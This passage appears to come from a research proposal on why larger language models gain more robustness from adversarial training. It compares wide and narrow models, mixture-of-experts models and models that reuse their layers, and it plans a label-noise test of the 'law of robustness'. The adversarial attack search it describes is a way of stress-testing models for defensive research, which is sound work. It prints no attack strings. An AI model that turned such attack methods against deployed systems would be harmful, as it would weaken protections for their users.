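An unfinished model is at a slight disadvantage because its learning rate is still high. Before comparing it with a finished model, the researcher should therefore train it for a short extra period while gradually lowering the rate.

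Next, the researcher fine-tunes all the models in the ordinary way until they are equally accurate on clean texts. Each model then goes through the same number of rounds of adversarial training, with the same number of attacked texts per round. The attack search runs for the same number of steps against every model, which removes the advantage that larger models got from the 2025 schedule. The main outcome is how much the odds of a successful attack fall per 1,000 attacked texts. The researcher also records how many search steps each model withstands before adversarial training, to check whether some models were already more robust.

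Two further comparisons separate parameter count from computation. One is between mixture-of-experts language models that have different numbers of experts but use the same computation per token. The other is between an ordinary model and a model that has the same number of parameters but applies each layer twice. The researcher would have to pretrain these models from scratch and also match them in skill.

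| Comparison | If parameter count matters | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Wide and narrow models with equal skill | The wide model gains more | Equal gains, if skill explains the size effect |
| Wide and narrow models with equal pretraining computation | The wide model gains more | Equal gains, if pretraining computation explains it |
| Many experts and few, with equal computation per token | The model with many experts gains more | Equal gains, if computation per input explains it |
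| Layers applied once and twice, with equal parameters | Equal gains | The model that applies them twice gains more, if computation or depth explains it |

If the wide model gained more in the first comparison, the cause could be its parameter count or the extra computation it does per token. The case for parameter count would be strong if the model with many experts also gained more. Equal gains in the comparison involving experts would be harder to interpret, because the experts might be redundant. The researcher could test for redundancy by removing some experts and seeing whether robustness changes.

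Each condition needs many repetitions with different random seeds and, where possible, separate pretraining runs. Every run should include the control task with an arbitrary rule, so that the researcher can subtract any general advantage in learning speed.

To test the law of robustness, the researcher would repeat the experiment with 10% of the training labels flipped and train the models until they had memorised the flipped labels. The law predicts that extra parameters will help more in this case than with clean labels. If they help equally in both cases, parameter count may still make adversarial training work better, but not because models need extra parameters to fit noise smoothly.
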